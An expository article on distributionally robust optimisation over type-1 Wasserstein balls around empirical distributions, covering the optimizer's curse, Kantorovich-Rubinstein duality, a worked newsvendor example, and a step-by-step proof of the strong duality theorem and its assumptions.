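# Type-1 Wasserstein balls around empirical distributions: the duality theorem, the Lipschitz condition and their use in data-driven optimisation

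## Deciding from a sample: the problem and the Wasserstein ball

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. The decision-maker fixes a set of plausible distributions, rather than trusting a single estimate, and picks the decision whose worst-case expected loss over that set is lowest. A prominent version uses a ball around the observed data, which contains every distribution within a given distance of the sample. The distance measures the work of moving probability from one place to another. The method comes from operations research and statistics and is now used in finance, power systems, machine learning and control.

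The underlying problem is older. A firm must fix an order quantity or a portfolio, written x, before it learns the value of an uncertain quantity ξ, a vector of m numbers such as demands or asset returns. The vector ξ takes values in a set Ξ, the support set, and follows a distribution P. The firm's loss is ℓ(x, ξ). A stochastic program, a form that Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, minimises the expected loss over the set X of feasible decisions:

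J⋆ = inf over x in X of E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)]

(Here "inf" means the smallest value, or the limit that the values approach if no decision attains it; "sup" is its counterpart for the largest.) The trouble is that nobody observes P. The firm has N data points ξ̂_1, …, ξ̂_N, which it treats as independent draws from P, and the obvious substitute for P is the empirical distribution P̂_N, which gives each data point probability 1/N. Minimising the average loss on the data,

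Ĵ_SAA = inf over x in X of (1/N) Σ ℓ(x, ξ̂_i),

goes by the name of sample average approximation, or SAA. Under mild continuity conditions its value and its solutions converge to the true ones as N grows. But Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that SAA grew up in settings where P is known and a computer can draw more samples cheaply. When N is small and new data are expensive, its decisions tend to do badly on new data.

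### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm compares two suppliers. Each truly costs 10 per order on average, but the records are short, and each supplier's sample average comes out at 9 or 11 with equal probability, independently of the other. The firm picks the supplier with the lower sample average. At least one supplier shows 9 with probability ¾, so the chosen supplier's sample average is ¾ · 9 + ¼ · 11 = 9.5 on average, while its true average cost is 10. Each supplier's sample average is unbiased, so the gap of 0.5 comes entirely from taking the minimum.

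The example adapts one from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which named the effect. For three options with identical true values and independent, normally distributed estimates, they put the average disappointment at 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates; for ten options it is 1.54. Disappointment shrinks when the options truly differ, because the best one is then more likely to look best in the sample. (Smith and Winkler corrected their numbers for that case in 2007, and the pattern held.) It also shrinks when the estimation errors are positively correlated. If the two suppliers' records always agreed, the firm would expect to pay 10 on average and would pay 10. SAA scores every decision on the same data, so similar decisions share much of their error, and a long list of near-identical candidates causes less disappointment than the ten-option figure suggests.

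The direction of the error is general, and the proof is short. Let x⋆ be the truly best decision and x̂ the SAA decision. Since x̂ minimises the sample average, Ĵ_SAA is at most the sample average loss of x⋆. Now average over all the samples that P could have produced. The sample average loss of x⋆ becomes J⋆, and no decision has a true expected loss below J⋆, so

average of Ĵ_SAA ≤ J⋆ ≤ average true expected loss of x̂.

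Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives essentially this argument for a finite list of options. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality and connects it with overfitting in machine learning. More data narrow the gap, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability of an over-optimistic estimate does not vanish as N grows. Even for one decision fixed in advance, the sample average typically falls below the true mean about half the time.

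The winner's curse also occurs in practice. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) searched the recent literature on data-driven decisions and traced inflated promises of benefit to this selection effect, using the matching of refugees to places as their case study.

### Ambiguity sets and the certificate

DRO replaces the single distribution P̂_N with an ambiguity set 𝒫, a family of distributions against which the decision should hold up:

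Ĵ_N = inf over x in X of sup over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)]

The inner supremum is the worst-case expectation of the decision x. If the true P belongs to 𝒫, the robust decision's out-of-sample performance, meaning its expected loss under P, is at most the optimal value Ĵ_N, which therefore serves as a certificate for the decision. The optimal value of SAA, by contrast, is optimistic on average.

A valid certificate does not imply a better decision. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, stress that DRO solutions sometimes beat SAA on new data but are not guaranteed to. They show that one can always beat SAA by also allowing models that optimise against the *best* distribution in a set, though those decisions are more sensitive to errors in the model.

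The decision then depends on the set of distributions. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that a set containing only P gives back the stochastic program, while a set containing every distribution on Ξ gives classical robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome and ignores how likely it is. A long-standing compromise admits all distributions with a given mean and variance. But very different distributions can share these moments, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that such a set always keeps implausible distributions that ample data could rule out. A ball around P̂_N avoids this because its radius can shrink as data accumulate, but defining the ball requires a notion of distance between distributions.

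### Moving probability: the type-1 Wasserstein distance

Picture two distributions as two piles of sand of equal weight. A transport plan is an instruction for reshaping one pile into the other: it fixes how much sand goes from each origin to each destination. Formally, a transport plan Π between Q₁ and Q₂ is a joint distribution of a pair (ξ₁, ξ₂) in which ξ₁ on its own follows Q₁ and ξ₂ on its own follows Q₂. Moving one unit of probability from ξ₁ to ξ₂ costs the distance ‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖, and the type-1 Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

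d_W(Q₁, Q₂) = inf over plans Π of ∫ ‖ξ₁ − ξ₂‖ Π(dξ₁, dξ₂)

The type-p Wasserstein distance uses the p-th power of the distance between points as the transport cost and takes the p-th root of the minimum expected cost. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) remark in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that if both distributions sit on finitely many points, computing the distance is the classical transportation problem of linear programming.

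A small case can be done by hand. Let the data be the two numbers 0 and 4, so that P̂₂ puts ½ on each. Let Q put ¼ on 0, ½ on 3 and ¼ on 6. Here is one plan:

| From \ to | 0 | 3 | 6 | Total leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | ½ |
| 4 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Total arriving | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 1 |

Its cost is ¼ · 0 + ¼ · 3 + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5, so the distance is at most 1.5. Another valid plan sends a quarter of the mass from 0 to 6 and the half at 4 to 3, which costs ¼ · 6 + ½ · 1 = 2. The Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula below shows in one line that no plan costs less than 1.5, so the distance is exactly 1.5.

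The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution is

B_ε(P̂_N) = all distributions Q on Ξ, with finite average norm ‖ξ‖, for which d_W(P̂_N, Q) ≤ ε.

The radius ε has the same units as ξ. If ξ counts crates, then ε = 1.5 allows probability mass to move by up to 1.5 crates on average. With ε = 0 the ball contains only P̂_N, and DRO becomes SAA.

The radius ε limits only the average distance that probability moves, so a tiny amount may move very far. If the only data point is at 0, we can move a fraction ε/ρ of its probability to a point at distance ρ, and the average distance moved is ε however large ρ is. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this construction with the loss ξ². The expected loss is ερ, which grows without limit as ρ does, so the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. How fast the loss grows far from the data determines whether the worst case is finite,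 and the duality theorem gives the exact condition.

### Steepness and the Kantorovich-Rubinstein formula

The distance above depends on a norm ‖·‖, a rule for measuring the length of a vector. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, the Euclidean norm is ordinary length, and the ∞-norm takes the largest absolute coordinate. Each norm has a dual norm,

‖z‖∗ = sup over ‖ξ‖ ≤ 1 of ⟨z, ξ⟩,

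where ⟨z, ξ⟩ is the sum of the products of the coordinates. It measures how steep the linear function ⟨z, ξ⟩ is when steps have length at most 1 in the original norm. Take z = (3, 4). If the 1-norm measures steps, the best use of one unit is to spend it all on the second coordinate, and the steepness is 4. Under the Euclidean norm it is 5. Under the ∞-norm both coordinates may move by a full unit, which gives 7. So the choice of norm changes the price of robustness.

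The Lipschitz constant of a function f, linear or not, is the smallest L with |f(ξ) − f(ξ′)| ≤ L ‖ξ − ξ′‖ for all ξ and ξ′ in Ξ. On the whole space, ⟨z, ξ⟩ has Lipschitz constant ‖z‖∗. The function ξ² has a Lipschitz constant on any bounded interval but not on the whole line. A function with a jump has none on any interval around the jump.

Kantorovich and Rubinstein connected steepness with transport. Their formula is

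d_W(Q₁, Q₂) = sup of E_Q₁[f] − E_Q₂[f] over all f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved the duality theorem for distributions with bounded support, and later work extended it to unbounded support. One of its two inequalities is easy to prove. If f has Lipschitz constant at most 1, then under any transport plan the difference between its expectations under the two distributions is the average change in f from the start of a move to its end, which is at most the average distance moved. Every such f therefore gives a lower bound on the average distance moved under every plan.

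Let f rise with slope 1 from f(0) = 0 to f(3) = 3, fall to f(4) = 2 and rise again to f(6) = 4. Its slope is never steeper than 1. Its expectation is ½ · 3 + ¼ · 4 = 2.5 under Q and ½ · 2 = 1 under P̂₂. The difference is 1.5, so no plan can have a transport cost below 1.5. The plan in the table has exactly this cost, so it is optimal.

For the other half, Kuhn and colleagues start from a more general duality, which they explain with a haulier. The haulier buys sand at each origin ξ₁ for a price g(ξ₁) and sells it at each destination ξ₂ for a price f(ξ₂). The customer accepts as long as f(ξ₂) − g(ξ₁) never exceeds the distance between the two points, since otherwise moving the sand unaided would be cheaper. Kantorovich's duality theorem equates the haulier's largest profit with the lowest transport cost. For fixed buying prices, the highest selling price the customer accepts at ξ₂ is the smallest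 value of g(ξ₁) + ‖ξ₂ − ξ₁‖ over all origins ξ₁. This is a minimum of functions with Lipschitz constant 1, so its own Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Given such an f, the lowest acceptable buying price at ξ₁ is the largest value of f(ξ₂) − ‖ξ₂ − ξ₁‖ over all destinations ξ₂, which equals f(ξ₁) because of the Lipschitz condition. The function f therefore gives both the buying and the selling prices, and the haulier's profit is the difference between the expectations of f under the two distributions.

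For decisions, the useful consequence is a bound. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L in ξ, applying the formula to ℓ/L gives, for every Q in the ball,

E_Q[ℓ(x, ξ)] ≤ (1/N) Σ ℓ(x, ξ̂_i) + Lε.

The worst-case expectation is therefore at most the average loss on the data plus a penalty Lε. Determining whether this bound is tight requires the duality theorem.

### Why not a Kullback-Leibler ball?

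The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, is an older and very popular way to compare distributions. The divergence of Q from P̂_N is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that Q and P̂_N assign. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to any region where P̂_N gives none, and P̂_N gives positive probability only to the N data points. So every member of a Kullback-Leibler ball around P̂_N is a reweighting of the observations. If the true P has a density, as models of demand and returns usually assume, it gives the N data points total probability zero and lies outside the ball whatever the radius. Swapping the two arguments of the divergence does not help, because every member of the resulting ball must give each data point positive probability, which a distribution with a density cannot do. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn put it, such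 balls contain P with probability 0.

The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around the empirical distribution can contain distributions that have a density. For example, with one-dimensional data, we can spread the mass 1/N at each data point evenly over the interval that reaches 2ε to either side. The mass moves an average distance of ε, so the resulting distribution is in the ball, provided that Ξ contains these intervals.

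Gao and Kleywegt show that the problem is not limited to densities, with an example in which all distributions are on the same 256 grey levels of a digital image. The decision-maker has a low-contrast copy of a true image. The divergence between the true image's histogram and the copy's is 5.05, but for a third image, too dark to show much detail, it is only 2.33. Any Kullback-Leibler ball around the copy that is wide enough to include the true image therefore also includes the dark one. The type-1 Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one, so the true image is closer, as it should be. The divergence compares the two histograms level by level and ignores which grey levels are close to each other. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) make a related point in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*: two models can produce the same samples with high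 probability and still have infinite relative entropy.

Still, a set that does not contain P can give good bounds. Kuhn and colleagues report that the swapped version of the Kullback-Leibler set, with a radius that shrinks like 1/N, yields asymptotically the least conservative upper confidence bound on an expected loss at a fixed confidence level. Containing P is therefore a convenient sufficient condition for a certificate to hold, but not a necessary one. The argument for transport distances is strongest when nearby values of ξ mean similar things and the sample is too small to include every value that matters.

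### History

The worst-case approach goes back to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor, a seller who must stock up before demand is known. He looked for the order quantity with the highest expected profit under the worst demand distribution among those with a given mean and variance. Delage and Ye named the field distributionally robust optimisation in 2010. Pflug and Wozabal were the first to study ambiguity sets built from optimal transport, in a 2007 paper on portfolio selection where ξ could take only finitely many values. In 2012, Wozabal reformulated the problem for continuous ξ as a finite but non-convex program. Solving it required slow global optimisation, with no guarantee of finding the optimum.

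This changed when Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (preprint 2015, journal version 2018) and, in parallel, Zhao and Guan showed that for many losses the worst-case problem over a type-1 ball around the data is a finite convex program. In 2016 Blanchet and Murthy proved the underlying duality for very general spaces and transport costs. A few days later Gao and Kleywegt posted a similar theorem, with a constructive proof that covers Wasserstein distances of every finite type. Blanchet and Murthy remarked that this proof seemed to assume a locally compact space, which would exclude the random processes they cared about but not vectors of m numbers. Blanchet and Murthy's paper appeared in a journal in 2019, and Gao and Kleywegt's in 2023. By July 2025, when Kuhn and colleagues published their long survey in *Acta Numerica*, the subject was organised around duality for worst-case expectations.

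## The duality theorem, proved step by step

For a loss with Lipschitz constant L, the worst-case expectation is at most the average loss on the data plus Lε. The duality theorem gives the exact worst-case expectation, even for many losses that are not Lipschitz. The decision x plays no part in the proof, so we fix it and write ℓ(ξ) for ℓ(x, ξ).

### The statement

Take a closed support set Ξ in m dimensions, N data points in it, and any real-valued loss ℓ on Ξ that is measurable, a technical condition that every loss in practical use meets. Then for every radius ε > 0,

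sup over Q in B_ε(P̂_N) of E_Q[ℓ(ξ)] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/N) Σ s_i(λ) },

where s_i(λ) = sup over ξ in Ξ of [ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖].

The left side is the primal problem and the right side is its dual. Each side equals +∞ exactly when the loss lacks linear growth, that is, when no constants M and λ satisfy ℓ(ξ) ≤ M + λ‖ξ‖ on all of Ξ. For example, both sides are infinite for the loss ξ² on the whole real line, because ξ² − λ|ξ − ξ̂_i| is unbounded above for every λ.

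The unknown in the primal problem is a distribution, which takes infinitely many numbers to describe. In the dual it is the single number λ, and each s_i(λ) asks for the best point ξ, which has m coordinates. One can also write the dual as a minimisation of λε + (1/N) Σ s_i over the N + 1 numbers λ, s_1, …, s_N, subject to

s_i ≥ ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖ for every i and every ξ in Ξ.

This form has finitely many variables but infinitely many constraints, one for each pair of a point in Ξ and a data point. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the primal problem has infinitely many variables and finitely many constraints. The dual is finite-dimensional in its variables, but a computer cannot necessarily solve it as it stands. If the loss has many peaks, maximising ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖ over Ξ can be as hard as any global optimisation problem. The dual reduces to a finite convex program only for certain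 losses.

For a fixed ξ, the expression ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖ is affine in λ, and a supremum of affine functions is convex. The dual objective is therefore convex in λ for any loss ℓ, so a simple one-dimensional search solves the outer minimisation. When the firm also optimises over x, λ becomes another decision variable, and if the loss is convex in x, the dual objective is jointly convex in x and λ.

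### λ as a price

An opponent wants to raise the firm's expected loss by moving probability away from the data points. In the primal problem he has a budget of ε for the average distance moved. If a price replaces this budget, he may move probability any distance but pays λ for each unit of distance. He then moves the mass at ξ̂_i to the point where the loss minus the transport cost is highest, and s_i(λ) is that maximum. If the loss is in euros and ξ counts crates, λ is in euros per crate.

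The term λε in the dual is the total penalty for using the whole transport budget ε. When λ is small, the opponent's best response moves probability much further than ε on average, so the dual objective overstates the harm he can do within the budget. When λ is very large, he moves no probability, and λε penalises transport that never takes place. At the minimiser λ⋆, one of the opponent's best responses moves probability by ε on average. If λ⋆ = 0, the budget no longer constrains him. Blanchet and Murthy interpret this case as a radius large enough to move all the probability to the places where the loss is highest.

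The price also measures what a little more caution costs. Write V(ε) for the worst-case expectation at radius ε. Putting λ⋆, the best price for ε, into the dual for another radius ε′ gives

V(ε′) ≤ V(ε) + λ⋆(ε′ − ε).

If λ⋆ is 3 euros per crate, widening the ball by a tenth of a crate raises the worst case by at most 30 cents.

Failure probabilities give another reading of the price. Let the loss be 1 on a closed set A of failures and 0 elsewhere, so that the expected loss is the probability of failure. At price λ, a move from ξ̂_i into A earns 1 and costs λ times the distance from ξ̂_i to A, and it pays only if that distance is below 1/λ. The dual becomes

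min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − λ · dist(ξ̂_i, A)) },

a formula that Blanchet and Murthy derive for any starting distribution. The only facts about the data that matter are their distances from failure.

### Three data points

A seller has stocked 5 crates. Each crate of unmet demand costs 3 and each unsold crate costs 1, so the loss at demand ξ is 3(ξ − 5) if ξ is above 5 and 5 − ξ if it is below. Demand lies in Ξ = [0, 10], and the seller has seen demands of 2, 4 and 6. The losses at these demands are 3, 1 and 3, which average 7/3.

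The function ℓ(ξ) − λ|ξ − ξ̂_i| is piecewise linear, with kinks at 5 and ξ̂_i. Its slope increases at 5, so the maximum cannot be there. It must be at the data point ξ̂_i or at one of the endpoints, where ℓ(0) = 5 and ℓ(10) = 15.

| Data point | Stay | Move to 0 | Move to 10 | s_i(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 − 2λ | 15 − 8λ | 15 − 8λ up to λ = 3/2, then 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 − 4λ | 15 − 6λ | 15 − 6λ up to λ = 7/3, then 1 |
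| 6 | 3 | 5 − 6λ | 15 − 4λ | 15 − 4λ up to λ = 3, then 3 |

Moving a data point to 0 is never the best choice. From 2, for example, it beats moving to 10 only when the dual multiplier is above 5/3, and staying is then better than both. A data point stops moving when the multiplier reaches its gain per unit of distance from moving to 10. This is 12/4 = 3 for the point 6, 14/6 = 7/3 for the point 4, and 12/8 = 3/2 for the point 2.

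Adding up the last column gives the dual objective:

| Price | Dual objective |
|---|---|
| λ ≤ 3/2 | 15 + (ε − 6)λ |
| 3/2 ≤ λ ≤ 7/3 | 11 + (ε − 10/3)λ |
| 7/3 ≤ λ ≤ 3 | 19/3 + (ε − 4/3)λ |
| λ ≥ 3 | 7/3 + ελ |

The numbers 6, 10/3 and 4/3 are the average distances that the three points move at those values of the multiplier. As the multiplier increases, the objective falls while this distance exceeds ε and rises once it is below ε.

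For ε = 0.5 the objective falls until λ = 3 and rises afterwards. For ε = 1.5 it already turns at λ = 7/3, because 4/3 is less than 1.5. The inner maximisations at these two prices are:

| Data point | λ = 3: stay, to 0, to 10 | s_i(3) | λ = 7/3: stay, to 0, to 10 | s_i(7/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, −1, −9 | 3 | 3, 0.33, −3.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, −7, −3 | 1 | 1, −4.33, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3, −13, 3 | 3 | 3, −9, 5.67 | 5.67 |

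The worst-case expectation for ε = 0.5 is therefore 3 · 0.5 + (3 + 1 + 3)/3 = 3.83. For ε = 1.5 it is (7/3) · 1.5 + (3 + 1 + 5.67)/3 = 6.72, slightly below the 6.83 that the Lipschitz bound gives with L = 3. At the optimal λ = 3, the point 6 has the same penalised loss whether it stays in place or moves to 10, and the same is true of the point 4 at the optimal λ = 7/3.

Repeating the calculation for every radius gives the whole curve V(ε). It starts at 2.33 and rises with slope 3 to 6.33 at ε = 4/3, with slope 7/3 to 11 at ε = 10/3, and with slope 3/2 to 15 at ε = 6. It then stays flat, since 15 is the highest possible loss. The slopes are the optimal dual multipliers, and they fall as the radius grows because the opponent first makes the moves that add the most loss per unit of distance. The proof below depends on this shape.

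### The easy inequality

Take any distribution Q in the ball. Some transport plan carries P̂_N to Q over an average distance of at most ε. (The definition of the Wasserstein distance uses an infimum over plans, but when cost equals distance a cheapest plan always exists.) The plan starts from only N places, so it amounts to N instructions. For each data point ξ̂_i there is a distribution Q_i on Ξ that describes where the mass 1/N at that point ends up. In the language of probability, Q_i is the conditional distribution of the destination when the origin is ξ̂_i. Putting the pieces together,

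Q = (1/N) Σ Q_i, and the average distance moved is (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖.

Conversely, if N distributions Q_1, …, Q_N have an average distance of at most ε, their equal-weight mixture lies in the ball. The worst-case expectation is therefore the largest value of (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(ξ)] over all choices of N distributions, subject only to the transport budget. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn begin their proof this way.

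The Lagrangian is a standard device that turns a constraint into a charge. Here it is

(1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(ξ)] + λ(ε − (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖).

If a fixed plan Q_1, …, Q_N stays within the budget, the bracket is nonnegative, and the infimum of this expression over λ ≥ 0 is the expected loss, attained at λ = 0. If the plan exceeds the budget, the bracket is negative, and the expression tends to −∞ as λ grows. Plans that exceed the budget therefore don't affect the supremum, so the supremum over plans of the infimum over λ is exactly the worst-case expectation.

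We now choose λ first and let the opponent respond. For every plan within the budget and every λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is at least the expected loss, because the added term is not negative. Its supremum over all plans is therefore at least the worst-case expectation for every λ, and so is the infimum of these suprema over λ. This is the usual rule that "sup inf" never exceeds "inf sup".

The reversed problem is much simpler. Collecting terms turns the Lagrangian into

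λε + (1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖].

With λ fixed, the N distributions no longer share a budget, and the opponent can choose each Q_i separately. An average can never exceed the supremum of the values that enter it, so no Q_i gives more than s_i(λ). And a point mass, which puts all its probability on a single ξ, gives exactly the value at that ξ, so point masses come as close to s_i(λ) as one likes. The opponent therefore gains nothing from spreading the mass of one data point once the price is fixed. The result is

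V(ε) ≤ λε + (1/N) Σ s_i(λ) for every λ ≥ 0.

This half of the theorem, weak duality, needs no condition on the loss beyond measurability and also holds at ε = 0. Because of it, software that stops early with a slightly wrong λ still returns a valid upper bound, provided it has not underestimated the inner maxima.

Blanchet and Murthy split the gap between the two sides into two parts. For a given plan and price, the dual objective exceeds the expected loss by

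(1/N) Σ E_{Q_i}[ s_i(λ) − (ℓ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ̂_i‖) ] + λ(ε − average distance moved).

Neither part can be negative, so a plan within the budget and a price are both optimal, with equal values, exactly when both parts are zero. This means that the plan sends probability only to destinations that are best at that price, and that it uses the whole budget unless the price is zero. In the seller's example with ε = 0.5, moving probability 1/8 from 6 to 10 meets both conditions at λ = 3.

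### The hard inequality

It remains to show that the dual bound equals the worst case for some multiplier. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive this from a known strong duality theorem for moment problems, in which the unknown is a distribution and the constraints fix or bound some of its averages. The proof of that theorem uses convex analysis in infinite-dimensional spaces. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, avoid this by treating the worst case as a function of the radius, V(ε), and using only facts about functions of one variable.

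The function V never falls as ε grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. It is also concave. To see this, take Q₀ within distance ε₀ of P̂_N and Q₁ within distance ε₁, and mix them with weights 1 − t and t. Mixing their transport plans in the same proportions gives a plan for the mixture, with an average distance of at most (1 − t)ε₀ + tε₁. The expected loss of the mixture is the same weighted average of the two expected losses. So

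V((1 − t)ε₀ + tε₁) ≥ (1 − t)V(ε₀) + tV(ε₁).

V is therefore either finite for every radius or infinite for every positive radius. If it were infinite at one radius, mixing a small weight of distributions with arbitrarily large expected loss from that ball into P̂_N would make it infinite at every smaller positive radius as well.

Assume first that V is finite. For each price λ ≥ 0, define

S(λ) = sup over ε ≥ 0 of [V(ε) − λε].

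This is, up to signs, the Legendre transform of V. Geometrically, the line with slope λ and height S(λ) at ε = 0 is the lowest line of that slope that lies on or above the whole graph of V. In terms of the opponent, S(λ) is the most he can earn when he may buy any budget at price λ. He will not buy more budget than his plan uses, so

S(λ) = sup over all Q of [E_Q[ℓ(ξ)] − λ d_W(P̂_N, Q)].

If we split the plan by data point and use point masses, as before, the right side becomes (1/N) Σ s_i(λ). Zhang and colleagues note that S(λ) is of interest in its own right, as the value of a problem that replaces the hard limit ε with a penalty on the distance.

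The second transform goes back from prices to radii. Zhang and colleagues cite the general theorem that transforming a concave function twice returns the function, apart from possible trouble at the edge of its domain. With one variable, a ruler shows why. Fix ε > 0. Since V is concave and ε is not at the edge, some straight line touches the graph at ε and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ⋆ be its slope, which cannot be negative because V never falls. Then V(ε′) ≤ V(ε) + λ⋆(ε′ − ε) for every ε′ ≥ 0. Rearranged, this reads V(ε′) − λ⋆ε′ ≤ V(ε) − λ⋆ε, and taking the supremum over ε′ gives S(λ⋆) ≤ V(ε) − λ⋆ε. Hence

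V(ε) ≥ λ⋆ε + S(λ⋆) = λ⋆ε + (1/N) Σ s_i(λ⋆).

Together with the easy inequality, this proves the theorem. It also shows that some λ⋆ attains the minimum. If V is infinite for positive radii, then S(λ) is infinite for every λ, and both sides of the theorem's equality are +∞. The journal version, *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describes the proof technique as one-dimensional convex analysis.

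In the seller's example with ε = 0.5, the touching line has slope 3 and starts at 7/3, the average loss on the data. With ε = 1.5, it has slope 7/3 and starts at 3.22, the average of the three inner maxima in the table.

Gao and Kleywegt prove the hard inequality by building distributions whose expected losses approach the dual value. The slope of the dual objective at λ is ε minus the average distance the opponent moves probability at that λ. He therefore moves it at least ε on average when λ is just below λ⋆, and at most ε when λ is just above. A suitable mixture of the two plans has an average distance of almost exactly ε and an expected loss arbitrarily close to the dual value. For the seller with ε = 0.5, when λ is just below 3, the opponent moves the point 6 to 10, which gives an average distance of 4/3 and an expected loss of 19/3. When λ is just above 3, he moves nothing and the expected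 loss is 7/3. Mixing the two plans with weights 3/8 and 5/8 gives an average distance of 0.5 and an expected loss of 3.83. A separate construction handles the case in which λ⋆ is the smallest λ at which the dual is finite, where the mixture may need to send a small share of the probability very far away.

The construction is longer than the touching-line argument, but it shows where the worst case comes from. Gao and Kleywegt also get the shape of the worst-case distributions from it.

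### Why measurability is harmless here

In the proof above, the opponent chose the best destination, or nearly the best, separately for each origin. This step needs more care if the ball is centred on a distribution other than P̂_N. If the origins form a continuum, uncountably many separate choices may not combine into a transport plan with well-defined probabilities. It is also not obvious that the best net loss, as a function of the origin, has an expectation.

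The proof requires the expectation of the best net loss at each origin to equal the supremum, over all transport plans, of the expected net loss. Zhang and colleagues call this condition the interchangeability principle and prove that the dual formula holds for every positive radius if and only if the principle holds for every positive value of the dual multiplier.

With N data points the principle always holds, because the opponent needs only N destinations, and any N points with mass 1/N each form a probability distribution. If some s_i(λ) is infinite, he can pick a destination that makes the net loss as large as he likes. Zhang and colleagues express this by saying that every subset of Ξ is measurable with respect to P̂_N, since sets of probability zero can be ignored. The loss must still be measurable, or E_Q[ℓ(ξ)] would be undefined for some Q in the ball.

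### What the different versions assume

Four versions of the theorem are in common use, each with different conditions. The most important term is upper semicontinuity. A function is upper semicontinuous if, as its argument approaches any point, the amount by which its values exceed the value at that point, if any, shrinks to zero. Where such a function jumps, it takes the higher value.

| | Loss | Support set | Centre of the ball | Transport cost |
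|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | Maximum of finitely many concave, upper semicontinuous functions | Closed convex subset of m-dimensional space | Empirical distribution | A norm |
| Blanchet and Murthy | Upper semicontinuous, with a finite expectation at the centre | Any complete separable metric space | Any distribution | Lower semicontinuous, and zero only for staying put |
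| Gao and Kleywegt | Measurable, with a finite expectation at the centre | Any complete separable metric space | Any distribution | A power p ≥ 1 of the metric |
| Zhang and colleagues | Measurable, with an expectation above −∞ at the centre | Any, if the interchangeability principle holds | Any, if the principle holds | Measurable, and zero for staying put |

For a type-1 ball around N data points, every real-valued loss meets the conditions on the expectation at the centre, because its average over those points is finite. The general spaces are used for other problems, such as Blanchet and Murthy's random processes and Gao and Kleywegt's process-control problem, where each ξ is a finite collection of points in time.

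For data-driven decisions, the versions of the theorem differ in the losses and support sets they cover. If demand comes in whole crates, Ξ is a set of integers, which is not convex, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's version does not apply. If the loss is 1 when demand strictly exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, it takes the lower value at its jump, so Blanchet and Murthy's version does not apply. The other two versions cover both cases. Gao and Kleywegt, who assumed upper semicontinuity in their earlier version, remark that it helps ensure that a worst-case distribution exists but is not needed for the two problems to have equal values.

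Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's narrower version requires concave pieces and a convex support set. These conditions make it possible to write the problem as a finite convex program, which a computer can solve directly. They also let the formula hold at ε = 0, where the general theorem can fail.

### Radius zero

Let every data point be 0, let Ξ = [0, 1], and let the loss be 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere on (0, 1]. At radius 0 the ball contains only P̂_N, and the true worst-case expectation is ℓ(0) = 0. The dual objective at ε = 0 is

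sup over ξ in [0, 1] of [ℓ(ξ) − λξ].

For any λ, 1 − λξ tends to 1 as ξ decreases to 0 through positive values. The dual value is therefore 1, and the duality fails.

The formula is right at every positive radius ε. Moving all the probability from 0 to min(ε, 1) gives a distribution within Wasserstein distance ε and raises the expected loss to 1, which is also the dual value. But V jumps from 0 at ε = 0 to 1 at every positive radius, so the proof fails at ε = 0. It needs a line that touches the graph of V there and stays on or above it. Such a line would have to start at height 0 and be at least 1 at every positive radius, which no finite slope allows. At ε = 0 the dual formula gives 1, the limit of V from the right.

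Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this example to show that the certificate can fail to converge to the true optimal value as the radius shrinks, even with perfect data. Gao and Kleywegt point out that squared loss on the whole line fails for a different reason. With a single data point, the true value at radius 0 is the loss at that point, but the dual gives +∞ because squared loss grows faster than any multiple of the distance from the point.

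Upper semicontinuity and linear growth together rule out both failures. If the loss has linear growth, then for large λ the transport penalty on a distant move exceeds any gain in loss, so only very short moves need to be considered. Upper semicontinuity ensures that these moves gain almost nothing. As λ grows, each s_i(λ) therefore falls to ℓ(ξ̂_i), and the dual value at ε = 0 is the average loss on the data, which matches the primal value.

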